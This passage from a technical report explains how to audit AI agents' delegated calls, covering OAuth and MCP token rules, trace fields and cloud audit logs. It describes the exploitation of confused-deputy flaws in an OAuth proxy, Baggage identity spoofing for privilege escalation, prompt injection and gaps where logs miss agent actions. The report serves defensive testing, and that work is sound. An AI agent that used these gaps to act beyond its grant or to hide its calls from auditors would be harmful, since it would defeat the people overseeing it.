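The lookup of customer 67890 in the earlier injection example falls outside this grant, so the database can refuse it and log which limit the call exceeded.

The standard defines a few common fields and lets the designers of each API, the interface through which programs call a service, add their own:

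| Limit on the agent | Scope | Rich Authorization Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | Yes | Yes, in the actions field |
| Particular record | Not normally | Yes, in the identifier field |
| Recipient or amount | Not normally | Only if the API defines a field, as the standard's payment example does |
| Task | No | Only if the API defines a field |
| Number of uses | No | Only if the API defines a field |

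One example token in the standard also has a transaction identifier for tracing a payment across a provider's services. An identifier like this could link logs that token exchange leaves unconnected, but the standard doesn't require one.

The permissions in the issued token may differ from those the agent requested, because the user may approve less or the authorization server may fill in missing details. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, an application asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user selects the record during approval, and the granted permission contains the identifier patient-541235. Adding details during approval partly answers Zhou and Zhang's objection that an agent's plan is incomplete when the user delegates the task, but it works only if someone is there to choose.

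A tester should therefore get the granted permissions from the authorization server or the receiving service. The agent's log may contain only the request, and the authorization server may omit some values from the copy it returns to the agent. The authorization server must make the granted permissions available to the receiving service, either in the token or in response to a query about the token.

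Comparing two grants takes some care because each API defines its own fields. Permission to write may include permission to read in one API but not in another, and there is no standard method of comparison. A finding of excess scope therefore has to rely on the specific API's rules.

The core MCP authorization specification does not include token exchange or Rich Authorization Requests in its list of the standards it builds on. A tool server can therefore follow the specification fully and still receive tokens that contain no actor or record number.

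### MCP's rules for tool servers

The core specification is much stricter about where a client may use a token. To support the audience check, an MCP client must name the tool server when it requests a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support binding the token to its audience. According to Model Context Protocol's security considerations, the binding works only with that support.

#### How token passthrough damages an audit trail

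If a tool server forwards the token it received, its own logs and those of the service behind it become less useful. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the tool server may be unable to tell its clients apart, because it may not be able to read a token that another service's authorization server issued. The service behind it may log a request that appears to come from a party other than the tool server. In Dana's case, the database's log might suggest that the agent's runtime called it directly, and an investigator would have no reason to examine the tool server.

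Passthrough is fairly easy to recognise if both services log token identifiers. The same identifier in both logs means the tool server forwarded the token, and the audience claim shows which of the two services should have rejected it. The logs should contain identifiers or decoded claims, not the tokens themselves. Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker who steals a logged token can make requests that look legitimate.

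Under the ban, the database's log should correctly identify the tool server as its caller, though still not necessarily Dana as the user.

#### What a refusal reveals

Suppose Dana's agent has a token with the scope customers.read and calls the delete tool. Model Context Protocol recommends that the tool server return a 403 error with the code insufficient_scope and a list of the scopes the operation requires. A client acting for a user should then request a broader token or handle the error in another suitable way. It should retry the call no more than a few times.

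The refusal shows that the tool server checked the call, when it did so, and which scope was missing. But a refusal followed by a successful deletion doesn't prove privilege escalation, because the client may have obtained a broader token properly. The tester has to find out whether the authorization server issued a new token in between, and whether Dana or a company policy approved it. If the deletion succeeded with the old token, either the tool server applied its check inconsistently or someone changed its rules between the two calls.

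A deployment that keeps only the protocol's own messages will have weaker evidence about the calls its tool server allowed than about those it blocked. Neither the authorization specification nor its security considerations require the server to record that it compared the token with the operation and found it sufficient.

This procedure also makes tokens broader over time. When the client asks for more access, it combines the scopes it requested earlier with those in the latest refusal. By the end of a long task, the agent may hold every permission any step required. A token can also be broad from the start, because the client should request every scope the tool server advertises if the server's first response doesn't specify one. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to be minimal, but a developer may list every scope. To report excess scope, a tester needs the token in force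 at the time of the call, not just the one from the start of the session.

### The OAuth proxy confused deputy

Tool servers can also become confused deputies while a user is approving access, before the agent has called any tool. This can happen when the tool server is a proxy for an outside service, such as an online file store. Model Context Protocol lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

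- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service's authorization server, whichever application is calling.
- Applications can register themselves with the proxy, and each receives its own ID.
- Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside authorization server leaves a cookie in the user's browser so that it need not ask again.
- The proxy doesn't get the user's consent for each application before sending the user to the outside service.

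Suppose Dana approved the proxy when she connected her company's agent. An attacker then registers another application with the proxy and persuades Dana to open a link. The outside authorization server recognises the proxy's ID and Dana's cookie, so it skips the consent screen. The proxy then gives the attacker's application access in Dana's name. No language model is involved, but the proxy is a confused deputy because it used Dana's approval to serve an application she had never approved.

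The proxy can fix this by keeping a list of the applications each user has approved and checking it before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must show the application's name, the access requested and the address where the proxy will send the result.

The outside service's logs would probably look normal, showing a known client, a signed-in user and an earlier approval. Only the proxy deals with the new application under that application's own ID, so only the proxy's log could show that the application registered and then received access as Dana without her approval for that application. If the proxy logs only its own calls to the outside service, its log will be no more informative than the outside service's.

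The July 2026 specification deprecates this form of registration but keeps it for compatibility. The preferred replacement identifies an application by a web address that the application controls. This makes the application easier to trace, but the proxy still needs to ask the user, who may never have heard of the application.

### Enterprise-managed authorization

In a company, the user may not be the right person to authorize access. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that lets the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins, decide instead. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement that the extension was stable, Okta was the first supported identity provider, Anthropic had added the extension to Claude, and tool servers from Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several other companies supported it.

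For Dana, the procedure has four steps:

1. She signs in to the agent's software through the identity provider, and the software receives an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is.
2. The software asks the identity provider to exchange the ID token for an identity assertion grant. The identity provider checks the company's policy and either issues the grant or refuses.
3. The software presents the grant to the tool server's authorization server and receives an access token.
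4. It calls the tool server with the access token.

Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the grant as a statement that a particular user, through a particular client, may reach a particular server. The format comes from an internet standards draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), which lists its claims. The grant must identify the issuer, the user, the client and the authorization server that will receive it, and must have a unique identifier, an issue time and an expiry time. It may include a scope, detailed permissions of the kind in Rich Authorization Requests, and an actor claim.

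The actor claim is the least developed part of the format. A client may send an actor token, but the draft has no rules for processing it or for deciding whether the grant should name an actor. An earlier version discouraged clients from sending one, and Aaron Parecki announced the removal of that language to the working group in April 2026. The client ID is only a partial substitute because, as Parecki and colleagues note, checking it does not by itself identify or authenticate an actor. If the same software runs five agents for Dana, grants without an actor claim may not show which of them acted.

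Dana may also have different identifiers in the two systems. The receiving authorization server has to match the identity provider's identifier for her to a local account, and its policy may allow it to create that account during the exchange. The draft recommends but doesn't require that the grant include her email address or local identifier to help with the match. If the grant has neither, a tester may find two logs that refer to her under different names.

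#### Three limits, checked against the specifications

SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* reports several limits of this arrangement. SlashID sells monitoring products for these gaps, but the primary documents support most of its account.

The identity provider can record that it issued a grant, but not how the grant is used. In the official description of the procedure, the identity provider's part ends when it issues the grant, and the client sends tool calls directly to the tool server. InfoQ (2026) also reports that the enterprise layer does not inspect MCP traffic once the client has its token. Model Context Protocol's announcement promises "one auditable trail across every connector", which could suggest a fuller record than the identity provider has. If Dana's agent got its grant at 14:02 and had read every customer record by 14:03, the identity provider's log would show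 only the grant at 14:02.

The identity provider's log may not show that the agent received access, because the tool server's authorization server makes its own decision and can reduce the scope or reject the grant. A tester needs the authorization server's log to find out what permissions the access token had.

SlashID also warns that a grant lasting 300 seconds can produce an access token that lasts a day. Both figures are illustrative values from the draft, where the example access token is valid for 86,400 seconds. They are not entirely consistent, since the decoded grant in the same example has issue and expiry times 1,000 seconds apart. The draft allows a day-long token but doesn't require one, because the receiving authorization server controls its own access tokens. MCP recommends that these tokens be short-lived.

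The difference in lifetimes matters when someone withdraws Dana's access. Model Context Protocol states that revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all MCP clients. This is true for new grants, because the identity provider can refuse to issue them. But an access token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the receiving authorization server is notified of the change and cancels the token. To report a stale permission, a tester needs the withdrawal time from the identity provider, the token's expiry time from the receiving authorization server, and the time of the call.

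The third limit is that the grant covers only one hop. Parecki and colleagues require it to name exactly one authorization server as its audience, so an agent cannot present it to another. The draft also makes it hard for a second agent to get its own grant. The identity provider accepts only proof of sign-in or a refresh token (a longer-lived credential for getting new tokens), and it must have issued that proof or token to the client making the request. If Dana's agent passes work to a finance agent that she has never signed in to, the finance agent has no suitable proof or token to exchange for a grant.

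SlashID is right that the grant itself keeps no record of the chain after the hop, but its conclusion is too strong for OAuth as a whole. The next service can use ordinary token exchange with nested actors if its authorization server supports it. The enterprise extension doesn't supply this, so a tester should not assume that a company using the extension has a complete chain.

Some tool servers fall outside the arrangement. SlashID gives the example of a developer who adds a local tool server with a personal access key in its settings. The identity provider is not involved in that server's calls and has no record of them.

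### Where the identity drafts stand

Most of the missing rules for actors are still proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

The identity assertion grant has the most formal backing because the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it, but it is still a draft. Version 04, dated 21 May 2026, was set to expire on 22 November, so a tester who relies on a particular clause should check for a newer version. Products already implement the grant and may follow different versions of the draft.

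Two individual drafts deal more directly with the actor claim. One of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token. The profile would also classify actors by type and let authorization servers and receiving services signal that they support it. Signaling support addresses the problem of a database that receives an actor claim and ignores it. The April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

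*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), addresses the weak record of earlier actors in nested claims. They point out that the existing standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain. Their draft, dated 15 June 2026 and expiring on 17 December 2026, defines six profiles. Some contain a declared chain, with full, partial or actor-only disclosure, and the draft also provides for verified chains. Disclosing the full chain helps an investigator but also gives every service on the path information about the company's internal systems.

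Neither individual draft has the standing of *RFC 8693*, so a tester can't treat a server's failure to follow one as a breach of an OAuth standard. For now, how much an actor claim proves depends on the authorization server that issued it. Before relying on the claim, a tester should ask the server's operator how the server authenticates actors and whether it preserves earlier actors when it exchanges a token.

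## What agent tracing formats record about users, scopes and permission checks

A token that names both Dana and her agent helps a tester only if some component copies those names into a record. The trace is often the first record a tester gets, and its contents depend on the conventions developers follow and the defaults of the software that creates the spans.

### The fields on a tool-execution span

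OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, agreed names and meanings for span attributes, so that one company's software can read another's traces. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, OpenTelemetry formed a group for generative AI in April 2024, which at first covered calls to language models and later added agents and MCP tool calls. In June 2026 the project moved this work to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August, so field names may change.

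The span for a tool call has the operation name execute_tool. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight attributes for it:

| Attribute | Requirement | Value for Dana's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | execute_tool |
| Error type | Required if the operation failed | Absent, since the deletion succeeded |
| Tool name | Recommended | delete_customer |
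| Tool description | Recommended if available | "Delete a customer record" |
| Tool type | Recommended if available | function |
| Call identifier | Recommended if available | An arbitrary string |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Customer 12345 |
| Result | Opt-in | "Record deleted" |

The traces don't record the user, the credential, the scopes or the result of a permission check. They include the customer number only if a developer has turned on argument recording. With the default settings, a tester can see that the agent called a delete tool without an error, but not which record it deleted.

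Neighbouring spans add little about users or permissions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* has fields for the method, the protocol version, the address of any resource and the session. A tester can trace a conversation or session identifier to Dana if the application separately records whose it was. As of 28 November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of attributes with the gen_ai prefix, had none for a user, credential, scope or decision. It marks every current attribute as moved to a new repository, which a tester should check for later additions.

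Dana's message is also missing by default, as is any email the agent read. OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. A developer can record them on the spans, or store them elsewhere under tighter access rules and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, but in April it had not settled on a common format for the reference. A tester who suspects prompt injection should therefore ask early whether such a store exists.

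Developers can still add identity themselves, using OpenTelemetry's general user attributes, which can go on any span. These include a user identifier, a hash of it, and user.roles, which lists the user's roles at the time of the event. If the runtime fills in user.roles at each call, readers can use the trace to tell Dana's two runs apart. Under Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1, adding tool spans without that field would not make this possible.

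### The removal of the scope field

OpenTelemetry once had a field for OAuth scopes. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Enduser* defined enduser.scope as the scopes or authorities the client currently held, taken from the access token or the application's security settings. A later version deprecated all the enduser fields and gave replacements for the identifier and the role, but not for the scope. The identifier has since returned, but on 1 December 2026 the entry for enduser.scope read "Removed, no replacement at this time".

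None of these versions gives a reason. Privacy is a possible one, since OpenTelemetry's older *General Attributes* text called the group sensitive and said software should drop it by default. But privacy alone doesn't explain the outcome well, because a scope such as customers.read reveals much less about a person than the user identifier that OpenTelemetry kept. A developer who wants to record scopes must now either use the deprecated name or invent one, and a tester may have to search for several names.

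OpenTelemetry also loosened its definition of enduser.id. It used to mean a username or client ID taken from the access token or the Authorization header of an incoming request. It now means a unique identifier for an end user, such as a username or email address, and the definition doesn't specify where the value should come from. An enduser.id of "dana" may therefore come from a checked token or be a string the application filled in.

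Even under OpenTelemetry's older, stricter definition, enduser.id didn't always identify a person. When an application called on its own behalf, the field held the application's client ID. The nightly job that removes duplicate customers would then appear to have an end user, and a tester might mistake the client ID for a staff member's ID.

### What MCP software emits by default

FastMCP is a framework for building MCP tool servers in Python. FastMCP has tracing on by default, but the operator must configure an exporter before any spans leave the program. It adds identity fields only to authenticated requests. In FastMCP's *OpenTelemetry*, the documentation defines enduser.id as the client ID from the access token and enduser.scope as the token's scopes. Dana's deletion might therefore produce these attributes:

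```text
mcp.method.name:  tools/call
gen_ai.tool.name: delete_customer
enduser.id:       support-agent-runtime
enduser.scope:    customers.read
```

The enduser.id field here identifies the agent's software, not Dana, despite its name. The scope is more useful because, if the deletion succeeded, it shows that the tool server accepted a delete request from a caller whose token allowed only reading, which points to a missing check. But the scope describes only the token the tool server received. If the server then used the shared account at the database, that account's broader permissions don't appear in this span. Field definitions may differ between versions, so a tester should confirm them for the installed one.

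FastMCP also has optional usage metrics, which count calls and failures. By default, these metrics identify the user by a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the token's subject or the client ID. If the operator chooses to record the identity itself, FastMCP puts it in enduser.id. That field may then refer to Dana in the metrics and to the agent's software in the trace.

FastMCP's metrics are poor evidence of refusals. An unauthorized tool call gets the error type tool_error, the same as a call to an unknown tool or a tool that crashed. FastMCP also omits the tool's name when it rejects a call, so that arbitrary names don't fill the metrics system. The trace is better evidence because, according to FastMCP's *telemetry*, the server span opens early enough to record a rejection by the authorization code. No matching field shows that a successful call passed a check.

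ToolHive runs MCP servers behind an authentication layer. Its feature proposal *Telemetry* explains that the authenticated user's identity is available for each call, and that the audit and rate-limiting code already reads it, but the tracing code doesn't. The proposal would add an option, off by default, to copy the token's subject into user.id. Unless an operator has such an option and turns it on, a span without a user doesn't mean that the call was anonymous, so the tester should ask for the audit log.

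Software can follow OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions closely without recording the user. MCP's C# library adopted them in January 2026, and *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (Copilot, 2026) lists the changes, which include the protocol version and corrected span names but no identity field.

FastMCP's identity fields and ToolHive's proposed identity field come from a token that the server has authenticated. Developers who write their own tracing code may take the identifier from a sign-in session, a form field or the model's output. The resulting attribute looks the same in every case, so a tester has to find the line of code that sets it before treating the attribute as evidence.

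### Baggage as unverified identity

An identifier may also arrive from another program. Baggage is a set of names and values that travels with a request from one service to the next, alongside the trace identifier. OpenTelemetry describes it as a way to pass on any data the developer likes, such as a client ID that later services can add to their spans. Ordinary web requests carry it in a header, and Model Context Protocol documents a place for it in the _meta field of an MCP request. For Dana's call it could be:

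```text
baggage: user.id=dana,agent.id=support-agent
```

Whoever sends the request can write anything in the Baggage. It has no signature, and nothing connects it to the access token in the same request. Suppose Lee, another support worker, calls the tool server with Lee's own token but sets user.id to "dana" in the Baggage. The token is valid, so the server accepts the call. If the tracing software copies the Baggage onto the span, the trace attributes Lee's call to Dana. A bug could have the same effect, for example if a runtime that serves several people fails to clear the previous person's identifier.

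Whether the value reaches the trace depends on the software. Honeycomb, a tracing company, says that Baggage values don't automatically become span attributes. A developer has to copy them or install a component that does. Pydantic's AI gateway copies every Baggage entry onto its span. A user.id may therefore be missing from a span even though the caller sent one, and its presence is only weak evidence that anyone verified it.

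Baggage is more reliable if a trusted gateway replaces the incoming value with the subject of a token it has checked. The identifier is then as trustworthy as the gateway and the services that pass it along. A tester can check for this replacement by sending a request with a known token and a different name in the Baggage, then seeing which name appears in the trace. The trace identifier is also supplied by a caller, so two spans with the same identifier belong together only if the programs behaved properly.

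A false user ID does more damage when a service uses it to decide what the caller may do. If the customer database looked up permissions by the user.id in the Baggage, Lee could change it to a supervisor's ID and delete records. This would be a privilege escalation, but the trace would show a supervisor making a permitted deletion.

### The Kubernetes proposal for recording decisions

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, proposal 0033 of its agentic networking project, covers traces from gateways and other proxies that sit between agents and tools. It recommends using Baggage to carry user.id, which identifies the person who delegated authority, and agent.id, which identifies the agent carrying out the operation. The stated reason is that services need these values for decisions at runtime, including authorization.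 The proposal doesn't explain how a service should verify them, so an implementer could easily introduce the flaw that Lee exploited.

It records the permission check much better. The gateway creates one span for the whole check and a child span for each rule it evaluates. Each child span records the rule's name, whether the rule matched, and whether it would allow or deny the call. The gateway stops at the first rule that decides the result, so the absence of spans for later rules doesn't indicate a missing check.

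Many systems refuse a call if no rule allows it. This default is easy to leave out of a log because there is no matching rule to record. The proposal therefore requires a span named default-deny, with its match set to true and its action set to "deny". A tester can then tell a call that no rule allowed from a call that no component checked.

In the proposal, event.action holds the decision, either "allow" or "deny", while event.outcome records whether the check itself worked. When a working check refuses a request, the action is "deny" and the outcome is "success". A search only for failed outcomes will therefore find broken checks but miss these refusals.

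Unlike MCP's own error messages, this proposal also records permitted calls, because the gateway creates a span for the rule that allowed them. The spans are therefore fairly close to a full authorization decision record, but they lack the inputs to the decision.

#### A refused deletion

One of the proposal's examples is almost the same as Dana's case. An agent asks to delete customer 12345, and a gateway refuses because support agents may not delete customer data. In shortened form, the trace is:

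```text
model call                    OK      342 ms
  tool call                   OK       12 ms   delete_customer_data
    gateway request           ERROR    17 ms   HTTP 403
      authorization           ERROR    15 ms   action: deny
        read_only_support     match: false     action: allow
        admin_only_delete     match: false     action: allow
        default-deny          match: true      action: allow
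      audit log               OK        2 ms
```

The agent's spans record the delete tool call with the status OK, although the gateway's spans show that the gateway refused it with a 403. A tester who received only the agent's spans would see no error and might report an unauthorized deletion that never happened.

This may be a slip in an illustrative example. The tool span lasts 12 milliseconds but the gateway request inside it lasts 17, which suggests someone wrote the trace by hand. But real software has had the same fault. In *OTEL*, strawgate audited FastMCP's spans and found that the client's span closed before the code raised the tool's error, so the span never got an error status. A tester should check an OK status on the agent's side against the server's span or the state of the database.

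The last rule in the example has a more obvious mistake. In the version of 23 March 2026, the default-deny span has the action "allow", although the proposal's text requires "deny". The parent span correctly has "deny", and the gateway did refuse the call. An implementer who copied the example could produce traces in which the deciding rule contradicts the decision, and a program that counts allowed calls from the rule spans would include this refusal. The project may have corrected the example since March, so a tester should read the current version before citing it.

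The displayed spans also lack a user identifier, an access token's scopes and the customer number. The number appears only in the body of the request. The proposal notes that its examples don't show every attribute, so an implementation could include more. With only the fields shown, a tester could fill in the requirements for a classic confused deputy as follows:

| Required fact | Refused deletion | If the gateway had allowed it |
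|---|---|---|
| Initiating user | Missing | Missing |
| Link from request to call | Trace identifier | Trace identifier, as far as the gateway |
| Credential's holder at the database | Not needed | Missing |
| Operation and resource | Tool name only | Tool name only |
| Holder's permissions | Not needed | Missing |
| User's permissions | Role, in the text of the error message | Only what the matching rule implies |
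| Outcome | Refused at the gateway | Missing for the database |

The refusal rules out a successful confused deputy through this call. If the gateway had allowed the deletion, the trace wouldn't settle the question, because the user's role appears only in the error message, which the gateway wouldn't write for a successful call. A matching rule named admin_only_delete would suggest that the gateway treated the user as an administrator, but it wouldn't show whether the role came from a verified token or from Baggage.

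### Reasons for leaving identity out

OpenTelemetry and the developers of these tools had reasons to keep identity out of traces. Many engineers in a company may have access to its traces for debugging, and a user identifier on every span shows all of them what each colleague or customer did. OpenTelemetry's older text said identity fields should be off by default, with a setting to retain them where policies and regulations allow. The ToolHive proposal notes that token subjects, though not credentials, can still identify a person or a customer organisation.

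Baggage can spread the same data outside the company. Pydantic warns that services may forward Baggage to third parties, and that its tracing software removes sensitive values from span attributes but not from the Baggage header.

Recording access tokens in traces is dangerous, just as logging them is, and FastMCP advises developers to keep raw tokens and other secrets out of span attributes.

Data volume is a good reason to keep user IDs out of metrics but a weaker one to keep them out of traces. A metrics system stores a separate series of numbers for each combination of attribute values, so 50,000 users can turn one series into 50,000. A span is a single record, and one more short attribute adds little to it. The ToolHive proposal follows this distinction by allowing user.id on spans and excluding it from every metric. Prompts and tool results can add much more to a span because they can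 be very large.

Many companies save only a fraction of their traces, so even a well-designed span may be lost. If a company keeps 10% at random, the record of Dana's deletion has a one in ten chance of being saved. Background tasks can lower the chance of keeping the full record. By default, FastMCP starts a new trace when a worker carries out a background task and links it to the trace of the original request. If each trace has an independent 10% chance of being kept, both will be kept for only 1% of tasks. An operator can instead put the work in the same trace, and the usual sampler then keeps or drops both parts together.

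TinyFish argues that the conventions are designed for people looking for bugs, while auditors also need authorization records and evidence of approvals. This explains the choice of fields fairly well. It is also a reason to keep the evidence of authority in a separate log, with fewer readers and no sampling, instead of putting it all in the trace. The log still needs a link to the trace, and FastMCP's documentation shows how a developer can create one by including the current trace and span identifiers in a log entry that a tool writes during a call.

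The objections are strongest for raw tokens and names, and much weaker for scope names and decisions, which reveal little about a person and take up little space.

### Safer fields to record

A developer can record most of what a tester needs without exposing a token or a name. For a refusal of Dana's deletion at the tool server, the fields could be:

```text
gen_ai.tool.name:    delete_customer
user.hash:           7c1e94...
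user.roles:          ["support"]
token.id:            a81f03...
token.scopes:        ["customers.read"]
security_rule.name:  support_read_only
event.action:        deny
```

The names token.id and token.scopes are invented for this example because OpenTelemetry currently has no field for scopes. An investigator can use the token's identifier to find the matching entry at the authorization server, but nobody can use the identifier to make a call.

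The user's hash must depend on a secret key. According to FastMCP, an ordinary hash of an email address offers little protection, because anyone who suspects that the user is Dana can hash her address and compare the results. FastMCP therefore requires a secret key to hash users in its metrics. The operator must use the same key across restarts and copies of the server, or Dana will appear as a different person under each key.

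Hashing user identities makes an investigation harder. A tester can see that the same user made two calls, but needs the operator to compute Dana's hash before connecting either call to her. If the runtime and the database use different keys, the same user will have a different hash in each log. The ToolHive proposal leaves open whether ToolHive itself or a later processing step should do the hashing, partly because of these problems with keys. A hash also remains personal data in practice, because whoever holds the key can identify the user by hashing each employee's identifier until one matches.

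The same method works for other identifiers. shinyOAuth, a library that adds OAuth sign-in to web applications, records a digest of the client ID in its spans. Kubernetes recommends hashing prompts when an agent retries a call with different wording. A tester can use a prompt's hash to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but can't read an injected instruction from it. Investigating a suspected injection requires the full text, preferably kept in the restricted storage that OpenTelemetry describes.

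These fields describe only the call to the tool server. The tool server may use a different credential to call the database, so the span for that call needs its own credential identifier, permissions and authorization decision.

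## What identity providers, gateways and cloud services log about delegated calls

The systems that an agent calls keep their own logs, which have an important advantage over the agent's trace because the agent's software didn't write them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes it a design principle that each service should record the request it received, whatever the agent reported sending.

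Suppose Dana's company puts a gateway between the agent and the customer database. Her deletion can then leave records in four places:

- The authorization server's log has the token's details: whom it names, which software requested it, its scopes and its time of issue. It usually has nothing about the calls that software made with the token.
- The gateway's log has the call, details of the token that came with it, and the gateway's own decision. It may not show what happened in the database afterwards.
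- The database's log has the credential that the database accepted and the effect on customer 12345. With a shared credential, it doesn't name Dana.
- The agent's trace can have the conversation, including Dana's request to tidy up. If the runtime didn't save her words, the other three logs are unlikely to contain them.

A tester needs facts from several of these logs to report a confused deputy, so the entries must share identifiers. Cloud platforms differ a good deal in which identifiers they record and whether they record the calls at all.

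### One email in three Microsoft logs

Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, has a feature called Agent ID that gives each agent its own identity, created from a template called a blueprint. In May 2026, Graeber had an agent send an email on his behalf with the subject "Here is your invoice", then traced the email through three logs (*Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*).

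The first log came from Exchange, the mail service. It recorded the user, the agent, the recipient, the subject line, a token identifier and a request identifier. The second came from Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services. It contained the same token and request identifiers, along with the token's scopes, including Mail.Send, and codes for the user's directory roles. The third was Entra's sign-in log, where looking up the token identifier gave the agent's display name and its blueprint.

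The token identifier has the same value in all three logs, although its field name differs (UniqueTokenId, SignInActivityId and UniqueTokenIdentifier), so the records can be joined without guesswork. The join also corrected the email's origin. The Exchange log gave one of Microsoft's own network addresses, while the Graph log had the address the request really came from.

Graeber found no field stating that the agent was acting for a user. He inferred it from two values in the sign-in log, one marking the caller as an agent and the other, notAgentic, marking the subject as a person. A tester who filtered out every record containing notAgentic would therefore lose the record of this delegated sign-in. The sign-in was also non-interactive, and the log describes the second authentication factor as previously satisfied, so the entry doesn't show that the user was present at the time.

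In this arrangement, the agent's authority is the overlap between its own permissions and the user's roles. The Graph log contains scopes and directory roles, which are some of the inputs for calculating that overlap, but the three entries don't include the calculation.

A fourth log records consent. Graeber approved access to the agent's blueprint, and the log entry gives the consent type as AllPrincipals, which in Microsoft's permission model covers every user in the organisation. Under this type of consent, a later action in Dana's name wouldn't show that Dana had approved anything.

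#### When the shared identifier is missing

Graeber also investigated an agent that acted on its own and added a new secret to a blueprint, which would let an attacker sign in as other agents. Entra's audit log marked the agent as notAgentic and left its blueprint blank, although Microsoft documents these fields as the way to recognise an agent. Graeber attributed the errors to the product being in preview. For now, a notAgentic value in that log doesn't prove that no agent was involved.

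The audit entry had no token or request identifier either, so Graeber matched it to a Graph request by time, agent and type of operation. He warned that such inference is error-prone, and his own records may be an example. The audit entry is for a new secret on the production blueprint, but the Graph request, made 59 seconds earlier, has the development blueprint's identifier in its address. Either the two entries belong to different requests or the published example has a wrong identifier.

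Timestamps can mislead even when the identifiers match. In both of Graeber's cases, the token's stated issue time is exactly five minutes before the sign-in that produced it. In the email case, the agent signed in 20 seconds before sending the email, but the general timestamp on the sign-in entry is almost two minutes after the email. Sorting the entries by that timestamp would make it look as if the agent sent the email before signing in.

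Microsoft says agent sign-ins can also appear in any of four sign-in logs, because some agents use a user's permissions and others use their own. Searching only the ordinary user sign-ins will miss agents that use their own permissions.

### An anonymous caller at the AWS gateway

Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) gateway for agents' tool calls, can write to CloudTrail, the general AWS audit log. CloudTrail entries normally identify the caller in the userIdentity field. For calls through this gateway, that field contains "anonymous", even when the caller presented a valid token.

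The reason is technical. AWS's usual identity field depends on AWS's own request signatures, whereas the gateway accepts JSON Web Tokens. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that the log instead keeps selected claims from the token, including its subject. In a sample entry from AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, a successful call has these fields, among others:

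```text
userIdentity:          anonymous
tool:                  SmithyTarget___ListTables
arguments:             REDACTED
jwt.claims.sub:        4ammgxxxxxxxxxxxm3b8c
jwt.claims.scope:      .../write .../read
jwt.claims.jti:        1234abcd-...
downstreamRequestIds:  H3RDH6T03DG1...
statusCode:            200
```

An investigator can use the jti claim, which identifies the token, to search the authorization server's log, and the downstream request identifiers to trace the call to the service behind the gateway. Few log formats provide both links. But the sample has no actor claim or agent field, and AWS redacts the arguments, so a call to delete customer 12345 would look the same as a call to delete any other customer.

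The subject in a log entry may not be a person. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, published a log entry from its troubleshooting of a gateway connected to Amazon Connect, a call-centre product. The subject was the name of the company's Connect instance, so all staff using it would presumably have been logged under the same subject.

Refusals are easy to miss because the gateway puts errors inside the response instead of in CloudTrail's usual error fields, so a standard search for AccessDenied misses them. AWS's sample log entry for a failed authentication has a 401 error and the message "Invalid Bearer token" but no claims, so the network address is the main clue to the caller's identity.

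These entries exist only if someone turned on logging before the call. AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* says that logging for tool calls is off by default and costs extra, and advises customers to consider how long they leave it on for a busy gateway. The entries go only to the account that owns the gateway, so a tester working for the company whose agent made the call has to ask the gateway's owner for them.

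CloudTrail records changes to the gateway by default and keeps them for 90 days. The sample entry for creating a gateway includes the role the gateway uses and the clients it accepts. Even without call logs, a tester can often learn from these entries whose authority the gateway had and which applications could use it.

### Two identities at Databricks

Databricks, a data platform where companies can also run agents, defines its identity fields more clearly than the others. In its *Audit log system table reference*, run_by is the identity that started an action and run_as is the identity whose permissions applied. Another field, acting_resource, names an application that acted for a user. If a row listed Dana in run_by and the shared account in run_as, it would contain most of what a tester needs to suspect a confused deputy.

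The row might not look like that in every product. Databricks' *Unity Gateway observability* tells administrators to use run_by and run_as to distinguish a human caller from an agent acting for that person. But in the forum thread *Does user_identity in system.access.audit reflect the actual logged-in user*, a customer, tetsuro, asked about applications hosted on Databricks, and another member answered that these fields are for jobs and shared group computing. A Databricks employee confirmed this. The two statements may both be right, since they concern different products. The member who answered also suggested a sensible test, which is to have a known user perform a known action and then read the resulting row.

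The same thread describes an application that uses a shared credential to call Databricks as a service principal, an account for software. The audit table then has the service principal's identifier in the email column, acting_resource is empty, and the person who was using the application isn't recorded.

Agents hosted as Databricks applications use a shared account by default, according to Microsoft's *Authentication for AI agents*, which covers Databricks on Microsoft's cloud. Acting as the individual user was still in public preview, and an administrator had to enable it. An agent can also use both, with the shared account for a common search index and the user's identity for restricted tables. Dana's name might then appear in the log entries for only some of the steps in a task.

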